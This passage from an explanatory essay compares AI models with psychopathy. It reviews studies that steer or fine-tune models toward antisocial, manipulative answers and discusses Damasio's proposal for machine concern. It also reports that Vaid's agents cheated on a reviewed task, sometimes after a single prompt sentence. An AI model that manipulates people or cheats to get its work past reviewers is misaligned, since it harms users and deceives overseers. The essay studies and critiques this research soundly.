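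Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, see a danger in this combination, drawing on a 2023 warning by Christov-Moore and colleagues that a system able to predict when people are most vulnerable might use this ability to manipulate them. They trained models on answers to questionnaires about psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Training on as few as 36 questions made the models' answers on other tests more antisocial too, in a pattern similar to that of people with these traits.

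In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) changed a model's internal activity instead. They gave Llama-3.3-70B 140 questionnaire items twice, instructing it to answer once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one. They found three internal features that were more active when it answered as the manipulative character, and strengthened them while the model answered new questions. On scales from 1 to 5, its callousness score rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while its cognitive empathy score fell only from 3.92 to 3.50.

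This looks like the popular image of the psychopath, who understands other people but doesn't care about them. However, the questionnaire measures cognitive empathy by asking people how well they understand others. The model's answers still described it as fairly perceptive, but Berg and Lulla did not test whether it was.

In Berg and Lulla's headline result, the model's score for antisocial choices in imagined situations rose from 1.38 to 2.15 out of 5. They report this as a rise of 10.62 standard deviations, which sounds more dramatic than it is because the standard deviation reflects only how much the model's answers varied over five nearly identical runs. Strengthening another set of features, which they had found by searching for words such as "narcissistic", made the model describe itself as more antisocial but didn't change its choices. A model's self-description can therefore differ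 from its behaviour, as a person's can.

Berg and Lulla also conclude that deception may work separately from exploitation, because the model was no more deceptive after they changed it. But in their main deception task, the model gave the same answers even when they told it to act as a Machiavellian character, so the task may have been unable to detect a change.

Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes a proposal by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio for giving AI something like concern. Developers would program a system to treat certain internal variables as its "health" and keep them in balance, which harmful actions would upset. Damasio says an empathic AI must behave as if harm to others were happening to itself.

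The important part of this proposal is the link between harm to others and harm to oneself. Decety's high scorers responded strongly to their own imagined pain but not to other people's, so vulnerability alone does not produce concern. A system that protected its own health without this link might become more selfish. There is also an ethical objection that a conscious machine might be able to suffer. *Artificial consciousness* describes a proposal to halt research on such machines until 2050 for this reason.

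Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, argues that AI agents and psychopaths both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion but can still work out how to reach their goals. In her view, psychopaths are conscious people who could in principle have these emotions, while AI agents lack them because they cannot feel anything. She still thinks the comparison is useful in law, because people who excuse psychopaths for lacking moral emotions should be able to say how that reasoning applies to machines.

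She writes that psychopaths cannot genuinely experience empathy, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. She also relies on Blair's early finding about moral wrongs and broken conventions, which later studies did not replicate.

Vaid's agents don't behave much like the "amoral calculators" she describes, either. About a third of them cheated after seeing a cheat that a reviewer had nearly always rejected. A calculating agent would have expected the same trick to fail, so imitation explains this better than cold self-interest.

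Others object to assuming that a machine's empathy must be fake. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that this assumption treats human empathy as the standard without justifying it, and that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on what the recipient believes about its source. A parent's empathy, for example, can help a child who doesn't recognise it. But a reply can help someone without being empathic, so its helpfulness doesn't show what the machine feels.

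### Where the comparison breaks down

The affective-deficit account of psychopathy is about how strongly people feel. People with psychopathy have feelings and know what pain is like, and researchers can compare their responses with those of other people. It is unsettled whether AI models have any feelings to measure. Researchers can test whether a model's considerate behaviour is stable, but they have no agreed way to test whether the model shares someone's distress. The third diagnosis therefore corresponds only loosely to a deficit of feeling.

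A prompt can also change the system that evaluators are trying to measure. An offender whom Meffert told to empathise was still the same man, with the same history and habits. A new prompt leaves a model's internal settings unchanged, but the model may then behave like a completely different character. Berg and Lulla's model scored 1.38 for antisocial choices by default and 4.83 when they told it to play a Machiavellian. Few people could change that much on request and sustain it in every situation.

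A model's own propensity is therefore harder to determine. Companies that offer chatbots usually write standing instructions that users never see, and different companies may give the same model different instructions. One sentence took Vaid's agents from rarely cheating to cheating nearly half the time. A cheating rate describes a model together with its instructions, its tools and the other agents around it, so it may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves elsewhere.

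Models are much easier to test repeatedly than people. The offenders in Meffert's study remembered the first run when they did the second, but evaluators can start a model afresh for every trial, change one sentence at a time, and repeat the test thousands of times.
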